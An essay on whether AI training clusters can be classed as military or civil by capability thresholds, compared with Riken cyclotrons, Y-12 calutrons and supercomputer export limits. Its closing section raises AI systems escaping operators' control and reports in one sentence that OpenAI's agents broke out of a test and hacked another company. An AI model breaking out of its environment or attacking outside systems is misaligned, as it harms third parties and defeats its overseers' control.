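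| Condition | Riken cyclotrons | Y-12 | 1990s supercomputers | AI training clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon needs a measurable output | Yes for bomb material, no for measurements | Yes | Partly | No agreed measure |
| Research needs far less of it | Yes | Yes for uranium, less clearly for other isotopes | No | No |
| Performance and output have a stable link | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conversion is slow and visible | Mostly | Partly | No | No |

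### Defending the scores

The Riken cyclotrons look civilian if they are judged by how much bomb material they could make. They could make only traces, which was all that experiments needed. To separate uranium in quantity, Nishina's staff would have had to take a magnet apart, as Lawrence's staff did in Berkeley, and then build an industrial plant.

Limits on production work badly if an instrument's output is knowledge. The Riken laboratory could check uranium samples for the army with the same kind of beam it used for biology, without converting any equipment, and nobody can say how many measurements a bomb needs. A production limit would have missed this work. That would have been tolerable, because a bomb programme also has to make its material somewhere, and the limit could still cover the enrichment plant.

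Y-12 is the best case for a capability test, but its medical isotopes complicate even that case. At their average wartime rate, the 72 calutrons in Beta 3, the building that later supplied hospitals, could have separated about 51 grams of uranium-235 a day from partly enriched uranium, or 25 kilograms in about 16 months. A legal limit of 25 kilograms a year, or 68 grams a day, would have exempted the building, but a limit of 25 kilograms in two years would have covered it. Research on uranium needs far less of it than a bomb does, but the isotope trade kept machines running that had nearly the capacity of a small weapons plant.

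The operators could also have gone back to separating uranium without rebuilding the calutrons from scratch, so Y-12 is rated only "partly" for conversion. They would still have needed the uranium, which inspectors can count.

Goodman and colleagues could name the slowest supercomputer that would do a particular military job, so the output was measurable up to a point. But a faster computer usually made a weapon better or cheaper to design, and seldom determined whether it could be built. Weather services and other civil users wanted the same speeds as the armed forces. Better programs kept reducing the speed that each job needed, and an operator could switch a machine to another job by running a different program.

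AI clusters score worst because nobody knows how much training computation a military use requires. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue that security risks do not grow in proportion to training computation, and that an adversary can build a system for one military task from specialised data, efficient algorithms and widely available hardware. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful effects before they occur.

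Testers can measure some dangerous abilities in a finished model, such as skill at breaking into computers, and such tests might one day provide the measure of output that AI clusters lack. But they would not provide a way to classify the cluster itself, because two developers with identical clusters can produce models of very different ability, and the same developer can get much more from the same cluster a year later.

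A running cluster can switch from civil to military work without any change that a satellite can see, which justifies the entry for conversion even if it may look harsh. A large cluster takes a long time to build and shows up in satellite pictures, but its construction reveals only that somebody will soon have a large computer.

### Are clusters too general to compare?

Some critics would reject the comparison before scoring it, arguing that nuclear machines had one purpose and AI has thousands. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that AI is useful across the whole economy and is "not itself a weapon".

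Klyman and Piliero make the most specific version of this argument in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). They accept that nuclear technology is dual-use but see "hard lines" between its peaceful and military sides. They write that a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and they see no peaceful purpose in either step. No narrow capability separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones in this way, because a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

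Critics of the comparison are right about AI, but they make nuclear equipment seem easier to classify than it was. Nishina's small cyclotron was used for botany and for the army's uranium project. The calutrons at Oak Ridge separated uranium for a bomb, as well as more than 230 stable isotopes. India's 1974 explosion used plutonium from a research reactor, and an official who relied on a strict line between civilian and military equipment would have approved that reactor's export. Critics who reject the comparison because cyclotrons had a single purpose make the same mistake the War Department made in 1945, when it ordered the Riken cyclotrons destroyed.

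Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference better in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They compare 24 technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civil economy. Military and civil uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, contrary to what Klyman and Piliero suggest, but the technology is also a niche one. An inspector in an enrichment plant therefore learns little about the country's other industries or weapons, so states could accept intrusive inspections.

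When a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need close inspection to detect cheating but cannot risk letting inspectors see so much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and find that states failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons.

Isotope separation plants and AI clusters differ in generality only by degree, but the difference is large. An inspector who knows that a plant separates uranium isotopes can draw up a short list of its likely purposes. Knowing that a cluster trains models narrows the possibilities much less.

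### Software, copies, distance and demand

The operator of an AI cluster can change its task by loading different software. The same chips, cables and cooling can train a model on medical scans and then one on satellite pictures of airfields. The speed of conversion affects how often an inspector has to visit. If conversion takes two years, a yearly visit is enough to catch it under way. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection times on similar reasoning. If a cluster can switch in minutes, scheduled visits can't be frequent enough, so the inspector has to monitor it continuously or trust the owner.

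Another difference from uranium is that a cluster's product, a trained model, can be copied. Uranium-235 in one bomb is not available for another, so inspectors can check a plant by comparing the amount that came in with the amount that went out. This check does not work for a model, because copying it leaves the original in place. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. In a 2024 study of computing power that Hatz reviews, Girish Sastry and colleagues consider the release of model weights a risk that has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

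The nearest nuclear equivalent to a copied AI model is published knowledge about weapons, but a group with a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium. A group with a copied model needs chips to run it, though far fewer than the developer used for training. A government may therefore classify the training cluster correctly and still lose control of the model trained on it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats how quickly AI spreads as its main difference from nuclear technology.

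Users are harder to find when they work remotely. Nishina's staff worked beside their cyclotron. Hospitals could use Oak Ridge's calutrons without visiting, but the isotopes they ordered had to leave the site, and somebody could weigh and record each shipment. A customer who rents an AI cluster sends data and receives results over a network, so neither the customer nor the product has to pass through a gate at the site.

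Civil demand may be the largest difference. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. The economic value of nuclear technology was then unclear and few places used it, whereas AI was already a major economic technology when they wrote. Governments also paid for and controlled the early nuclear work, while Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

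Commercial demand for AI clusters weakens a capability test in three ways. It lowers the chance that any given large cluster is doing weapons work. If one in a hundred is, a rule that labels them all military is wrong about the other 99. It also makes each mistake more harmful, because a wrongly restricted cluster may serve thousands of businesses. And it pays for faster chips every year, so ordinary commercial machines soon pass a limit that officials had meant for exceptional ones. None of this applied to calutrons, because hardly anyone wanted them except bomb makers and a few isotope customers.

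### What clusters share with a nuclear plant

Compute is still easier to govern than most of what goes into AI, because it is physical. A training cluster needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, as Y-12 did. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American advocacy group, cites an estimate that data centres use roughly 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity and could use 9 to 17 per cent by the end of the decade. The estimate covers data centres of every kind, but it suggests how hard the largest would be to hide.

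AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear comparison but notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers the supply of high-end chips much more concentrated than that of uranium and the equipment for processing it. In this respect, compute is easier to control than uranium.

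AI Frontiers replies that chips are a poor analogue for plutonium because governments cannot reliably keep others from getting them. Smugglers have moved many chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and slightly weaker models could be good enough for most military work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

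Part of this disagreement comes from comparing chips with uranium. A chip is more like a centrifuge, because it processes something else and is not used up. Governments have a mixed record of controlling such machines. Export controls slowed several countries' enrichment programmes, but Iraq bought much of its equipment openly and hid a plant full of separators. A similar record with chips would be useful, but it would not amount to control over them.

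Baker gives the most detailed argument that inspectors could monitor AI clusters effectively. He finds no known major failures in the strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification system, although weaker early versions missed secret programmes such as Iraq's. States have also accepted more intrusion than one might expect. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under a later treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on an opened missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

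From this record Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of checking large training runs could become no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame, provided two demanding conditions are met. Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments must set up an initial, incomplete inspection system that they can strengthen quickly. He also lists major differences between the two cases. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find some distance away, but AI training leaves no obvious equivalent. Inspectors of AI may also have to work out from software or hardware what a machine is being told to do, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

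Daley (2026) is less hopeful in *Proving the Negative*, which applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. A large cluster is as visible as a missile silo, but, as in a biology plant, permitted and forbidden work can use the same equipment. To check that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might need records of the chips, their connections and their workload. Those records could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers and which sites support its armed forces.

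Daley expects fear of spying to lead a government to hand over less data, which makes the other side less certain, so it asks for more access and the fear grows. Better analysis can make this worse, because the software that finds a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records. At some point politicians have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side based its number on seismology, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

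Baker and Daley disagree about how hard monitoring would be, but neither proposes to classify clusters as military or civil. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as a template, would have developers attest to their training computation, the model's size and type, the safety tests they completed, and the limits they declare on where and how people may use the model. Only the last of these concerns the user's purpose. The physical likeness between clusters and nuclear plants therefore supports rules about size much better than it supports a military label.

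### Learning from a case that does not match

Hatz argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology often miss how scholars use the comparison. Few scholars want to copy a nuclear rule unchanged. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others look for ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously. Many look for mistakes to avoid. For them, a difference can be as informative as a similarity, because it may explain why a rule that worked for uranium would fail for software.

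The cyclotrons are most useful as a warning against condemning a machine for what officials associate with it. The War Department made this mistake even though a capability test suits a cyclotron better than an AI cluster. Officials who condemned clusters on the same grounds would have less excuse, because clusters have more civil uses and are less closely tied to any weapon.

Zaidi and Dafoe also caution against relying on a single episode. Because one accident could have changed the outcome, they advise looking mainly at how people reasoned and reacted. This advice suits the Riken case, where a misread order may have decided the outcome, but the officers' readiness to carry it out did not depend on the misreading.

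People who favour thresholds should be similarly cautious about citing Y-12. It shows that a numerical threshold can work extremely well, but under conditions that only a few technologies meet. Anyone who cites nuclear safeguards as proof that AI thresholds will work has to show what in AI corresponds to the 25 kilograms.

### Dangerous whoever runs them

The strongest objection to this line of argument is that a very large AI system could be dangerous whoever owns it. If it could escape its operators' control, or help almost anyone carry out a devastating attack, a government would have little reason to care whether a university or an army owned the cluster.

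People close to the technology take this seriously. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They were concerned about the work of their own, mostly civil, employers. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the design of AI systems may soon shape world order as much as their users' choices do. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe could still describe accidents with AI as a danger that might seem fantastic. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and hacked another company without any military involvement.

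Nuclear regulators already judge equipment by its physical hazards when they deal with accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed SHINE's medical isotope units because of their heat and the risk of losing coolant, and it would have had the same concerns if the Pentagon had owned them.

Accepting the objection also makes a capability test easier to pass, because it removes two of the four conditions, both of which AI clusters fail badly. If officials no longer need to separate research from weapons work, it does not matter that research uses clusters as large as a weapons programme would, or how fast an owner can convert a cluster from one use to the other. The laws on training runs have this advantage because they apply to a company based on the size of its model and mostly do not depend on any claim about weapons.

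A threshold still has to meet the other two conditions. It must refer to some measurable danger, and the link between computation and that danger must hold for long enough to be useful. Better algorithms keep changing that link, so a legislature would have to revise the threshold often and back it up with tests of the models. This is difficult, but easier than working out from the chips alone whether their owner has military plans.

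The military question remains despite this objection. An air force choosing targets still has to know whether a data centre supports the enemy's forces, even if the models inside could be dangerous to everyone. Export officials who justify a limit by its effect on Chinese missiles still have to show some connection with missiles. They could instead defend the limit by arguing that large systems are dangerous in anyone's hands, but they would then have to explain why American companies may buy as many chips as they like.

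The objection also weakens the case for some exemptions. The European AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. This makes sense if the law is meant to protect consumers, but much less if the fear is that a powerful system might escape control, since an army's system could escape too. A government that takes the objection seriously should want some oversight of its own military clusters, even if outsiders never see the results.

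Calling every large cluster military would be a poor way to act on the objection. The label could expose civil data centres to attack in a war, and it would put defence officials in charge of overseeing them, though they may know little about the risks that worry AI researchers. A law can instead require anyone who trains a model above a certain size to report and test it, and reserve the label "military" for machines that serve an army.

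Even that law works only if danger grows at least roughly with size. If Gupta and Reddie are right that small, specialised systems can do serious harm, a rule about large clusters will miss them, whoever runs them. Regulators would then have to identify those systems by their data and abilities, because there would be no large building to find.
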